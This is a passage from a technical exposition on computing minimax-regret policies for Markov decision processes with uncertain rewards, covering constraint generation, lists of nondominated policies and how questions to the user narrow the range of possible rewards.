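Stoye goes further and identifies ambiguity, the lack of a single probability for each state, with menu dependence, meaning failures of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On this view, we should expect an agent that doesn't know the odds to show the changes of mind that critics complain about. His axioms also cover choice from sets that include every randomised mixture, as in an MDP. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) later adopts the weaker axiom unchanged to characterise a version of minimax regret whose choices stay consistent as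 information arrives.

Another defence works for some menus but not for D. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon instead of steak, then learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He detests both, but he switches to steak because such dishes suggest that the restaurant is good. Having a new policy available to a cleaning robot is usually no evidence about what its owner wants, so a planner can't justify switching from A to S in this way.

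The most important reply for Regan and Boutilier's framework is that an MDP has a fixed menu. Its states, actions and transitions determine the set of policies F, and the user's answers shrink R without changing F. The planner faces the doctor's situation only if someone edits the model. Menu dependence is therefore a smaller problem here than in shopping or medicine. It is also a smaller problem than the need for a common unit, which arises in every imprecise-reward MDP from the start.

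When a designer gives the robot a new action, F grows, and the planner may switch from one old policy to another even though neither uses the new action. The loss guarantee also depends on which policies are available. If the model includes only A, S and B, choosing A guarantees that the user loses at most 4. But if D was also possible and the designer left it out, a user whose true reward function is r₂ loses 8.

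## How is a minimax-regret policy computed, and why is it hard?

Planners usually solve an MDP by dynamic programming. They find the best action for the last step, then work backwards, choosing the best action for each earlier step given what follows, so they never have to compare whole policies. This does not work for minimax regret, because the adversary could pick a new reward function at every step. Regan and Boutilier instead optimise over whole policies, using a series of linear programs and one much harder calculation.

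### Why the planner can't work backwards

Regan and Boutilier rejected dynamic programming because, they said, it gives the adversary too much power. Calculating regret step by step lets the adversary change the rewards partway through. For example, one good hedge for the cleaning robot was to clean the kitchen for seven steps and then move to the hall for good, which has a maximum regret of 4.78. Against this policy, the adversary could make kitchen cleaning worth 0 and hall cleaning worth 1 for those seven steps, then swap the two rewards. The robot would earn nothing, while a policy that spent its time in the opposite rooms would earn about 8.5. The owner could never lose that much, because she has only one reward function. The error makes hedging look almost pointless, since cleaning the kitchen forever has a maximum regret of 9 against either kind of adversary.

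When the reward function is known, regret can be added up step by step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula that assigns each action a loss equal to the best value the agent could achieve from its current state minus the best it could still achieve after taking that action. The policy's regret is the expected total of these losses.

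Rigter and colleagues study tasks in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost, with uncertain costs and transitions. If the uncertainties in different states are linked, an adversary who chooses a new model at each step can make the maximum regret look larger than it is. When the transitions are known, they bound this error by (δ_C + 2δ_V)H, where δ_C is the most that an action's cost can differ between candidate models, δ_V is the most that the optimal cost from a state can differ, and H is an upper limit on the expected number of steps to the goal. Longer tasks can therefore produce larger errors. To reduce the error, they let the adversary change the model only every n steps. Raising n gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

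### When the feasible set has few corners

If the feasible set has only a few corners, the planner can solve the problem with a single linear program, as Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, shows. The planner first solves an ordinary MDP for each corner rᵢ to find the optimal value Vᵢ. It then solves:

minimise δ
subject to δ ≥ Vᵢ − f · rᵢ for every corner rᵢ, and f in F

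The conditions that define F are linear too. The program has one constraint for each corner, and the smallest δ that satisfies them all is the minimax regret. Xu also proves that some policy that depends only on the current state attains the minimax regret, so the planner can ignore policies that depend on the agent's history.

Only the corners of the feasible set need checking. For a fixed policy f, regret is the largest of the differences g · r − f · r over all policies g. Each difference is linear in r, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so regret on any line segment in the feasible set is greatest at an endpoint. Its maximum over the whole set is therefore reached at a corner.

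In the example with policies A, S and B, let a, s and b be their probabilities. The two reward functions give two constraints:

δ ≥ 10 − (10a + 4s)
δ ≥ 5 − (a + 4s + 5b)

The smallest possible δ is 8/3, at a = 5/9, s = 4/9 and b = 0, which is the mixture found earlier.

This method needs known transitions and randomised policies. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider a finite list of MDPs and allow only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. They prove that finding even one minimax-regret policy is then NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. Their proof turns a logical formula into a list of MDPs for which some policy has zero regret exactly when the formula can be true. These MDPs can differ in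 their transitions as well as their rewards, so the theorem does not show that banning randomisation alone would make the problem hard.

### Why many corners make it hard

A feasible set that gives each reward its own interval is a box, and a box with n unknown rewards has 2ⁿ corners. The hand-washing assistant has 12 unknown rewards, which give a manageable 4,096 corners. But even a small MDP with ten states and five actions has 50 separate rewards and so about 10¹⁵ corners, which is too many to write down a constraint for each one, let alone solve an MDP for each.

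Finding a policy's maximum regret is hard because the planner has to choose a reward function r and a comparison policy g together, and the objective multiplies one by the other. Either choice is easy if the other is fixed. With r fixed, the planner finds g by solving an ordinary MDP, and with g fixed, it finds r by solving a linear program. A large number of corners does not by itself make a problem hard, because a linear program can find a policy's lowest value over the same box without listing them.

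Alternating between choosing the reward function and choosing the comparison policy can get stuck. Suppose the planner wants the maximum regret of S and starts from r₂. The best policy for r₂ is B, which beats S by 1. With B as the comparison, r₂ still gives S the most regret, because B does worse than S under r₁. The search stops with a regret of 1, but the maximum regret of S is 6, which occurs under r₁ with A as the comparison. Regan and Boutilier tried an alternating method and found it promising, though only as an approximation.

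### What Xu and Mannor proved

Xu and Mannor (2009) state in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. The theorem in Xu's thesis, which includes material from that paper, is about evaluating a given policy. When linear inequalities define the feasible set, deciding whether the policy's maximum regret is at least 1 is NP-complete with respect to the number of states, actions and inequalities. NP-complete means that the problem is NP-hard but a yes answer is easy to check with the right evidence. Here, the evidence is a feasible reward function and a second policy that does better than the given one by at least 1 under that reward function.

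The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of linear inequalities in x₁, …, xₙ has a solution in which every xᵢ is 0 or 1. Xu builds an MDP in which the chosen policy always earns −1. The alternative leads to n states, each with two actions, one worth −xᵢ and the other −(1 − xᵢ). The feasible set allows any values between 0 and 1 that satisfy the inequalities. If xᵢ is 0.3, the better action in that state earns −0.3, and it earns 0 only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. The alternative can therefore earn 0, giving the chosen policy a regret of 1, only if the inequalities have a 0–1 solution. An algorithm that evaluated maximum regret quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether such a solution exists.

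Regan and Boutilier cite the result as showing that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. This doesn't follow immediately from the theorem, because a planner could in principle find that policy without computing its maximum regret. The gap makes little difference in practice, since the framework also needs the maximum regret to tell the user whether to keep answering questions.

More importantly, the proof uses inequalities that link the rewards of different states. In Regan and Boutilier's random test problems, each reward has its own interval, so this proof doesn't show that such problems are hard. NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases, so the theorem doesn't establish how long a typical problem takes.

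### Constraint generation

Most constraints in the large linear program have no effect at the minimax-regret policy, because only a few reward functions come close to causing the maximum regret. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 algorithm searches for those few using Benders' decomposition, a standard technique for splitting up large optimisation problems. It keeps a short list of witnesses, each a reward function paired with its optimal policy.

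The algorithm alternates between a master problem and a subproblem. The master problem is the linear program above, with constraints only for the witnesses on the list. Its solution is a policy f and a value δ. Since the list leaves out most of the feasible set, δ may be lower than the true minimax regret but never higher. The subproblem is to find the reward function in the whole feasible set under which f has the most regret.

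If that maximum regret equals δ, every constraint left off the list already holds, so the policy f is optimal and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new witness to the list and solves the master problem again.

In the example with A, S and B, suppose the list starts empty. Every policy then ties at a value of 0, the lowest possible regret, and the solver happens to return A.

| Round | Reward functions on the list | Policy from the master | Master value δ | Maximum regret of that policy | New witness |
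|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | 0 | 4 | r₂, with policy B |
| 2 | r₂ | B | 0 | 10 | r₁, with policy A |
| 3 | r₂, r₁ | A with probability 5/9, S with 4/9 | 8/3 | 8/3 | none |

In round 2 the master problem includes only the constraint for r₂, so it returns B, which has no regret under r₂ but a regret of 10 under r₁. In round 3 it must satisfy both constraints and returns the mixture. Both problems now give 8/3, so the algorithm stops.

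The policy can get worse from one round to the next, as it does here in round 2, so a planner that may run out of time should keep the best one found so far. After two rounds it would return A, with bounds showing that A loses at most 4 and that the minimax regret is between 0 and 4. On 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the master value and the maximum regret shrank very quickly at first. They also found that the algorithm needed relatively few constraints. A planner that can accept a slightly looser guarantee can therefore save a lot of time by stopping early.

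### Finding the witness

The master problem is quick to solve, since it is little more than the linear program for an ordinary MDP. Nearly all the time goes on the subproblem, which is the evaluation problem in Xu's theorem. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Xu arrived independently at a similar program, which in the notation used here is:

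maximise β · V − f · r
subject to, for every state s and action a:
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)
V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(s, a)(1 − I(s, a))
Σₐ I(s, a) = 1, with each I(s, a) either 0 or 1
Ar ≤ b

The policy f and the constants M(s, a) are fixed, and the solver chooses everything else. V(s) is the value of the witness policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the witness policy afterwards. The binary variable I(s, a) is 1 if the witness policy takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

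An ordinary MDP needs no switches because its linear program minimises V subject to V(s) ≥ Q(s, a), which lowers each V(s) to the value of the best action. The adversary maximises V, so the solver would raise it forever without the upper limit set by the third constraint. Where I(s, a) is 1, the term with M disappears and V(s) must equal Q(s, a). Where I(s, a) is 0, M(s, a) is large enough for the constraint to have no effect. The solver therefore can't return a value that no policy achieves.

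Xu uses a single M, the largest possible reward multiplied by the total discounted number of steps. This is large enough if no reward is negative. Regan and Boutilier calculate a tighter M for each state and action: the optimal value of the state with every reward at its upper limit, minus the value of the action with every reward at its lower limit. These extreme rewards don't have to be feasible together, because they only bound the gap between V(s) and Q(s, a).

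The program has one binary variable for each state-action pair. Ten states and five actions give 50 variables and 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible witness policies. A solver can rule out many of these policies in groups, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of states.

Xu uses the program in a subgradient method instead. In each round, the method finds the witness against the current policy, moves the policy's frequencies a short distance in the direction of the witness's reward vector, and returns to the nearest valid frequencies. Each step uses only the latest witness, whereas the master problem in constraint generation uses every witness found so far. Solving a mixed-integer program in every round is the bottleneck in both methods.

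### The linear relaxation

To solve the subproblem faster, Regan and Boutilier let the switches take fractional values. This change, called a linear relaxation, turns the subproblem into a linear program. A switch set to 0.5 leaves half of M in the constraint, so V can rise above what any policy could earn.

The effect can be large even in the robot's flat. The kitchen policy has a maximum regret of 9, and every M is 10. With fractional switches, the program returns a regret of about 52, although no policy in the flat can earn more than 10. But the reward function it selects, with 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall, is still the worst one for the kitchen policy. Regan and Boutilier therefore discard the regret value, keep the reward function, and solve an ordinary MDP to find the best policy for it. In the flat, this gives the correct regret of 9.

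The relaxation does not always select the worst reward function, but the one it selects is feasible. The regret of policy f under that reward function is therefore a lower bound on f's maximum regret. The master problem's value also remains a lower bound on the minimax regret, because each of its constraints belongs to the full problem.

Neither number is an upper bound, however, so neither gives the user a guarantee. If the relaxation misses the worst reward function, the algorithm may stop too early and report a maximum regret that is too low. The user might then stop answering questions because her possible loss looks acceptable when it isn't. The planner can prevent this by solving the exact mixed-integer program once, for the final policy. That gives the policy's true maximum regret, though it doesn't show that the policy is the best available.

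In tests on random MDPs, with 100 runs for the subproblem, Regan and Boutilier found that the relaxation's error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. The error in maximum regret was also small and did not grow with the number of states. Measuring the error requires the exact answer, so the tests could cover only MDPs small enough to solve exactly. The average error is also a poor guide to the worst error a user might face. The relaxation seems good enough for choosing which question to ask next, Regan and Boutilier's main purpose, but less suited to guaranteeing a limit on the user's loss.

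### How far the methods scale

In the random MDPs, each action could lead to only a few states, and the discount factor was 0.95. With five actions, the exact method's running time grew faster than linearly in the number of states. Regan and Boutilier concluded that the method was feasible only for small MDPs. They later cut the time by roughly a factor of ten on MDPs with three to seven states by using a list of the policies that could be optimal.

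The relaxation was far faster. Regan and Boutilier applied it to a problem with 90 states and ten actions, in which two servers share three units of computing resources, and each minimax-regret calculation took less than three seconds. They note that the calculation generally gets faster as the user's answers shrink the feasible set, so the first is usually the slowest.

Maximin takes much less computation than minimax regret. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, plan a route for a robot through a building where an opponent has hidden sensors. Each possible sensor placement gives a list of costs, and the goal is to find the mixture of routes with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Their fastest algorithm keeps short lists of routes and placements, and finds the best mixture of each against the other. It then adds the best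 route against the current mixture of placements, and the best placement against the current mixture of routes. When neither addition is new, the robot's mixture is optimal.

On a grid of 54 × 45 cells with 32 possible placements, this took 1.9 seconds, while a single linear program covering every placement took 56.8 seconds. On a grid of 135 × 113 cells with 92 placements, it took 18.3 seconds, while the single program took 8,713 seconds, though the computer ran short of memory while solving the single program. The largest grid had more than 60,000 cells and took about 41 seconds with 32 placements, on a computer with a 1 GHz processor.

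These times exaggerate the speed advantage of maximin over minimax regret. The robot's moves always succeed, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the best route, and the opponent has at most 328 placements to choose from instead of a whole polytope. Regan and Boutilier made a fairer comparison by running a version of the same algorithm on their own random MDPs. It was still significantly faster than computing minimax regret, because it needs only a pair of linear programs.

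A policy's lowest value is the minimum of f · r, which is linear in r. Regret also includes the value of the best policy for each r. That term is convex in r, and maximising a convex function over a polytope is hard in general. But the term also makes regret independent of the arbitrary zero point of each reward function. A planner that switches to maximin to save time loses this advantage.

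## How far does it help to list the policies that could be optimal?

If the planner had a list of every policy that is best for some feasible reward function, it could go through the list instead of searching for the adversary's policy. Regan and Boutilier tried this in 2010. The method works well when the list is short, and the list's length depends mostly on how many unknowns the reward function has.

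### Policies that are optimal somewhere

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the feasible set R. An adversary who maximizes regret always chooses a nondominated policy. Suppose the adversary picks a reward function r from R and compares the planner's policy f with a policy g that isn't optimal for r. Replacing g with a policy that is optimal for r raises g · r without changing f · r, so the regret goes up.

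Let V(r) be the value of the best policy for r. V is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex and made up of flat pieces, one for each policy that is best over some region of reward functions. In the example with policies A, S and B, let w be the weight on r₂ along the line between the two reward functions. A is worth 10 − 9w, S is always worth 4, and B is worth 5w. A is best up to w = 2/3, S from 2/3 to 4/5, and B after that. If S were always worth 3.5, it would never be best, because either A or B is worth at least 3.57 at every point on the line.

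Regan and Boutilier count ties as optimal. In the robot's flat, this makes even the shuttle policy nondominated, because every policy ties if cleaning earns nothing. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) require a nondominated policy to be strictly better than the others for some reward function. The planner can safely leave out a policy that only ever ties, because whenever that policy is optimal, another policy on the list earns just as much.

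### Small linear programs in place of a large search

In constraint generation, the slow step was the mixed-integer program that finds the witness against the current policy f. With a list, the planner instead solves a small linear program for each policy g on it:

maximise g · r − f · r
subject to Ar ≤ b

The largest answer is the maximum regret of f. In the flat, the list contains only the kitchen policy and the hall policy. To evaluate the kitchen policy, the planner maximises 9h − 10k over the square and gets 9 at k = 0 and h = 1. This is the policy's exact maximum regret, whereas the linear relaxation returned about 52.

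Xu and Mannor had proposed a single linear program with a block of constraints for each policy on the list. Regan and Boutilier compared the methods on very small random MDPs. With more than 1,000 nondominated policies, Xu and Mannor's program took over 100 seconds, and a version with fewer variables was only slightly faster. The fastest method went through the list inside constraint generation, which gave the tenfold speedup over the mixed-integer program. As the number of states grew, the mixed-integer program eventually became faster than both single linear programs, so having the list does not by itself guarantee a faster method.

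If the number of nondominated policies grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, the planner can build the list and compute minimax regret in polynomial time. This doesn't contradict Xu's hardness result, because his proof uses an MDP with n two-action states, in which as many as 2ⁿ policies can be optimal.

The tenfold saving also looks smaller once the time to build the list is included. Oh and Kim timed both stages and found that building the list took most of the total time.

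### Building the list with πWitness

Regan and Boutilier build the list with an algorithm called πWitness. They adapted it from a method for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent is unsure which state it is in. In those problems, a policy's value is linear in the agent's beliefs, just as it is linear in the rewards here.

The algorithm picks any feasible reward function, solves the MDP for it and puts the optimal policy on the list. It then takes a policy f from the list and considers every small change to it: if the agent starts in state s, it takes action a once and follows f from then on. Let f′ be the frequencies after such a change. A linear program looks for a reward function under which the changed policy beats everything on the list:

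maximise δ
subject to δ ≤ f′ · r − g · r for every g on the list, and Ar ≤ b

If δ is positive, the list is incomplete. The changed policy may not be optimal for r, so the algorithm solves the MDP for r and adds the optimal policy. It repeats the test with the same change until δ is no longer positive, then moves on to the next change. It stops when it has tested every change to every policy on the list. Regan and Boutilier call r a witness reward, but it is evidence that a policy is missing from the list, which is different from being the reward that maximizes a chosen policy's regret.

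The algorithm can't stop while a nondominated policy is missing from the list. If one is missing, there is some feasible r for which even the best policy on the list, f, is not optimal. A standard theorem about MDPs guarantees that changing one action in one state improves f under r. The changed policy then beats every policy on the list under r, so the linear program will find a reward function for which it beats them all.

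*A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs*, by Silva and Costa, corrects an error in the published formula for the changed frequencies. The formula counts the starting state s twice, once with the change and again as part of the unchanged policy. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in either room, and it earns 1 per step for cleaning the kitchen and nothing otherwise. The best policy is worth 10 from the kitchen and 9 from the hall, or 9.5 on average. "Changing" its action in the kitchen to staying there, which it does anyway, should leave the value at 9.5, but the published formula gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 9.75. The algorithm would treat the increase as proof that a policy was missing, and would never finish. Regan and Boutilier's tests did finish, so their code presumably used a different formula. In the corrected version, the policy keeps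 its usual frequencies only from the other starting states.

πWitness makes at least |S||A| tests for each policy it finds, and each test has a constraint for every policy already on the list. Long lists are therefore doubly expensive, because there are more tests and each one takes longer.

### How fast the list grows

The number of nondominated policies can grow more slowly than the number of states. In one set of tests, Regan and Boutilier described states by two to six yes-or-no attributes and let the reward depend on only two of them. Increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from 3.5 to 11, and the running time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds.

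They then fixed the number of states at 64 and let the reward depend on one to four attributes. Each attribute adds two unknown rewards, one for yes and one for no, so the reward dimension rose from two to eight. The table gives averages over 20 random MDPs.

| Reward dimension | Nondominated policies | πWitness time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 760 | 1,178 |
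| 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 |

The last figure is more than 22 hours, and the standard deviation across individual MDPs was almost as large as the average. Regan and Boutilier describe the earlier tests as having two-dimensional rewards, but those tests used two attributes and correspond to the row for dimension four. Their results at 64 states are close to that row.

These dimensions overstate the number of unknowns that affect the choice of policy. Raising both of an attribute's rewards by the same amount adds the same value to every policy, so only the difference between them matters. Thousands of policies can be optimal even in the last row's problems, where only four unknowns affect the choice.

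For the starting set, there is an exact method that needs much less computation. Each difference lies in an interval, so the possible values form a box with 16 corners. Xu's linear program for sets with few corners would find the minimax regret after solving 16 ordinary MDPs. Since only the corners matter, most of the 6,116 policies can't affect the answer.

Listing these policies is still useful because the feasible set changes. Each answer from the user cuts off some corners and creates new ones, and a policy that was optimal only in the middle of the set may be optimal at a new corner. Any policy that is nondominated in the smaller set was also nondominated in the larger one, so a complete list never needs additions. The planner can compute the list once, before querying any users, and reuse it after every answer.

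### What a partial list costs

If the full list is too long, the planner can use part of it. The partial list gives an estimate of the optimal value V(r) that is never too high. Let e be the largest gap between V(r) and this estimate over the feasible set. Regan and Boutilier prove that the minimax regret computed from a partial list is too low by at most e, and that the resulting policy's maximum regret exceeds the true minimax regret by at most 2e.

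The second bound can be halved. Under any reward function, the best policy on the full list beats the best on the partial list by at most e, so the chosen policy's true maximum regret is at most the computed regret plus e. The computed regret is never above the true minimax regret, so the policy's maximum regret is within e of the lowest possible. Regan and Boutilier in effect rely on this tighter argument in 2011, when they tell the user her loss is at most the computed regret plus e.

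If the planner leaves S off the list, the gap between S and the best listed policy is largest at w = 5/7, where A and B are equally good. Both are worth 3.57 there and S is worth 4, so e is about 0.43. The computed minimax regret is still correct at 8/3, because the adversary does best at the two ends of the line, where A or B is optimal, and so never needs S.

S starts to matter when the set shrinks. Suppose an answer shows that w is at least 0.7, where S is optimal. The true minimax regret is now 0.33. Without S on the list, the planner computes 0.13 and chooses B with probability 0.87 and S otherwise, but this policy can lose 0.43. If the planner reported 0.13 to the user, she might stop answering questions too soon. Adding e gives 0.56, a valid but rather loose limit.

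The planner in this example can still choose S, because the partial list restricts only the adversary. Xu and Mannor's program also builds the planner's policy from the list, so Regan and Boutilier's bounds don't apply to it. If the planner can mix only A and B, the lowest maximum regret over the whole line is 2.86 instead of 2.67, so the computed figure is too high rather than too low.

In practice, a fairly small part of the list seems to be enough. Regan and Boutilier ran πWitness on random MDPs with six reward dimensions, giving priority to the policies that had improved the value estimate most when πWitness found them. The error in minimax regret fell below 2% after 300 policies with 128 states, and after 500 policies with 256 states. Each minimax-regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds on average, fast enough for a conversation with a user. Generating the policies took up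 to two hours, but the planner can do that in advance. But Regan and Boutilier got the 2% figure by comparing the results with exact answers, and a planner without those answers can't use πWitness to calculate e.

### The region vertex algorithm

Regan and Boutilier fixed this in 2011 with the nondominated region vertex algorithm. It divides the feasible set into regions according to which policy on the list is best. Within each region, the list's estimate is linear and V is convex, so the gap between them is convex and is largest at a corner. Checking the corners of every region is therefore enough to find e.

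At each step the algorithm solves the MDP at the corners, adds the optimal policy from the corner with the largest gap, and works out the new regions. The steps below apply it to the line between r₁ and r₂, starting from r₁.

| Policies on the list | Corners, as weights on r₂ | Largest gap | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 4, at w = 1 | B |
| A, B | 0, 5/7, 1 | 0.43, at w = 5/7 | S |
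| A, B, S | 0, 2/3, 4/5, 1 | 0 | none |

A planner that could accept an error of 0.5 would stop with A and B, and the error would be guaranteed to be within that limit. πWitness gives no such guarantee at the same point.

On 20 random MDPs with 128 states, the error fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies, and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm also found the complete list faster than πWitness with six reward dimensions, but its advantage was smaller with eight. This is to be expected, because the algorithm has to list the corners of every region, and polytopes can have a great many corners in high dimensions.

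### Updating the list between questions

As the user's answers shrink the feasible set, some policies are no longer optimal for any reward function in it. The planner can test each policy with a linear program that searches for a remaining reward function under which the policy beats the rest of the list. If there is none, the planner drops the policy. The planner can skip this test and keep the policy if it has stored a reward function for which the policy is optimal and the answers haven't ruled that function out.

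Dropping policies from the list makes room for new ones. Regan and Boutilier run the region vertex algorithm on the smaller set while the user thinks about the next question, which reduces e without making the list longer. The update doesn't have to finish before the user answers, because a planner still using an older list can calculate its larger error and include it in the limit it reports.

They tested this on the hand-washing assistant, which has 12 unknown rewards. To keep each regret calculation within one second, they used a list with fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. They allowed ten seconds for updates between questions. With a fixed list, the limit on the user's loss stopped improving after about 40 questions, at roughly 18% of its starting value. With the updated list, the limit fell to 20% of its starting value in about 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for the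 fixed list, and the planner found the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

Both cases used the same rule to choose questions, so the difference comes from the quality of the list. However much the user says, the reported limit can never fall below e unless the planner also improves the list. This is a strong reason to update the list, though the test covered only one model and used simulated users.

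### Faster ways to find the policies

Oh and Kim speed up the search by working out each policy's region without reference to any other policy. A policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state is better than the one it takes. This condition gives at most |S||A| linear inequalities in the rewards, which describe the policy's region. The algorithm then steps just across each boundary of the region and solves the MDP there to find the neighbouring policy. In the example, stepping past w = 4/5 from the region of S leads to B.

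The work for each policy no longer depends on how many policies are already on the list, so the total time grows only linearly with the length of the list. Oh and Kim found that their method was typically orders of magnitude faster than πWitness on random MDPs.

Oh and Kim also tried a quicker, approximate version that follows random straight lines through the feasible set and collects the policies it passes. For MDPs with 64 states and four reward dimensions, the complete list had 10,697 policies on average. The approximate method brought the error in minimax regret below 5% in 26 seconds with 730 policies, while πWitness needed 243 seconds but only 72 policies. To get below 1%, the approximate method took 33 seconds. Oh and Kim give no such time for πWitness, which they stopped after 20 minutes. A shorter list may still make up for the slower start if a planner recomputes regret after each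 answer, because it has to go through the list every time.

The count of 10,697 looks inconsistent with Regan and Boutilier's 10 policies for the same number of states and dimensions. Oh and Kim probably counted one dimension for each attribute, where Regan and Boutilier counted two in their table. If so, 10,697 should be compared with 6,116 instead of 10.

Silva and Costa approach the same problem by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted amounts of each reward feature it collects. When nothing is known about the feature weights, the nondominated policies are the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Their algorithm, πHull, starts with a small polytope of known policies, takes the direction perpendicular to one of its faces as a set of weights, and solves the MDP for those weights. If the resulting policy lies beyond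 the face, the algorithm adds it to the list.

If we treat a policy's values under r₁ and r₂ as two features, A is at (10, 1) and B is at (0, 5). The direction perpendicular to the line between them has weights of 2/7 and 5/7, and the best policy for those weights is S. The region vertex algorithm solved an MDP at the same weights, so the two methods are closely related, and they share a weakness. Silva and Costa note that the number of faces grows linearly with the number of policies but exponentially with the number of features, at about 32 faces per policy for five features and about a million for ten. They therefore examine only some of the faces at each step. On MDPs with 50 states, each step took at most a quarter as long as in their version of πWitness, with similar accuracy, and a few policies were enough for a good decision.

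Researchers who study MDPs with several objectives have since found more structure to exploit. Their problem is very similar, because the planner knows how each policy scores on each objective but not how much weight the user gives each one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that, in almost all such MDPs, policies at neighbouring corners take different actions in only one state. After solving a single ordinary MDP, their algorithm can find every other corner by changing one action at a time and comparing the results. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar structure for agents that minimise their long-run average costs, where each corner on the front has at most |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours on the front. Even with a faster search, an exact method still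 has to visit every corner.

Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, give up exactness to visit fewer policies. They calculate how each possible change of action would shift a policy's total for each unknown reward. They group changes that shift the totals in similar directions, make all the changes in a group at once, and discard any policy whose totals fall inside the convex hull of those already found. They then find a user's best policy by asking her to compare policies on the list, without computing minimax regret.

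In tests on MDPs with 128 states and three unknowns, their method needed about 16 questions, while Weng and Zanuttini's method, which builds no list, needed 42. Both methods had an average error of about 0.15, in problems where no policy could earn more than 20. With four unknowns, the error rose to about 0.5 for both. The list was also much shorter than with three unknowns (32 policies against 154), which suggests that the search was missing many policies.

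The list saved computing time only in the smallest problems. With two unknowns, serving 50 simulated users took 100 seconds with the list, including the time to build it, and 502 seconds with the other method. With three unknowns, choosing from the finished list took 229 seconds per user, compared with 7 seconds for the other method, so the list would have been slower for any number of users.

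## How do questions to the user shrink regret?

A list of policies speeds up the regret computation, but only information about the user can reduce the regret itself. Each correct answer removes reward functions from the feasible set R, so no policy's maximum regret can rise, and the minimax regret usually falls. The user's patience is limited, so it matters a lot which questions the planner asks.

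### The elicitation loop

Regan and Boutilier's planner works in a loop. It computes the minimax-regret policy for the current feasible set R and reports how much the user could lose by using it. If she accepts that loss, the planner uses the policy. Otherwise it asks her a question, adds her answer to R as a new linear inequality, and recomputes the policy. In the 2011 version, the planner stops when the computed regret, plus any error from an incomplete list of policies, is at most a threshold τ fixed in advance.

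Suppose the cleaning robot's owner's true rewards are k = 0.6 for the kitchen and h = 0.9 for the hall, and the planner knows only that both lie between 0 and 1. The planner asks about the reward with the wider remaining interval, or about the kitchen if the intervals are equally wide, and uses the interval's midpoint as the bound.

| Question | Answer | Range of k | Range of h | Minimax regret |
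|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 4.74 |
| Is k at least 0.5? | yes | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2.86 |
| Is h at least 0.5? | yes | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.32 |
| Is k at least 0.75? | no | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.71 |
| Is h at least 0.75? | yes | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Is k at least 0.625? | no | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.75 to 1 | 0 |

After four answers, the kitchen policy can beat the hall policy by at most 7.5 − 6.75 = 0.75, and the hall policy can beat the kitchen policy by at most 9 − 5 = 4. The best compromise is to choose the kitchen policy with a probability of 16%, which limits the expected loss to 0.63 whichever policy is better. An owner who would accept a loss of 1 could stop there. The fifth answer lowers the kitchen policy's highest possible value to 6.25, which is below the hall policy's lowest, so the hall policy is certainly optimal and no more questions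 are needed, even though neither reward is known exactly.

### Bound queries as gambles

The owner can't answer a question such as "is k at least 0.5?" until the reward scale is fixed. Suppose the best outcome has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0. The planner can then ask her whether she would rather have the outcome in question for certain or a lottery with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst. The lottery's expected reward is 0.5, so if she maximises expected utility, she prefers the certain outcome exactly when its reward is above 0.5. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble. If the worst outcome has reward w and the best has reward m, the lottery for testing a bound b gives the best outcome with probability (b − w)/(m − w) and the worst otherwise.

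The user only has to state a preference, and her answer still gives the planner a linear inequality. But she has to judge the outcome without counting what it leads to. For example, a caregiver asked about a gentle prompt should ignore that it helps the person finish washing. If she includes that benefit, she makes the same mistake as the robot's owner who valued a move at 2.7 instead of 0.

### Which reward to ask about

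Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing bound queries. Both start from the gap, the width of the interval that remains for each reward:

Δ(s, a) = max { r(s, a) : r ∈ R } − min { r(s, a) : r ∈ R }

"Halve largest gap" picks the state-action pair with the largest gap and asks about the midpoint, as in the table above. It takes no account of how often any sensible policy would visit the pair. "Current solution" also uses the midpoint, but it picks the pair with the highest score, where f is the current minimax-regret policy and g is the witness policy that gives f its maximum regret:

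score(s, a) = max { f(s, a) Δ(s, a), g(s, a) Δ(s, a) }

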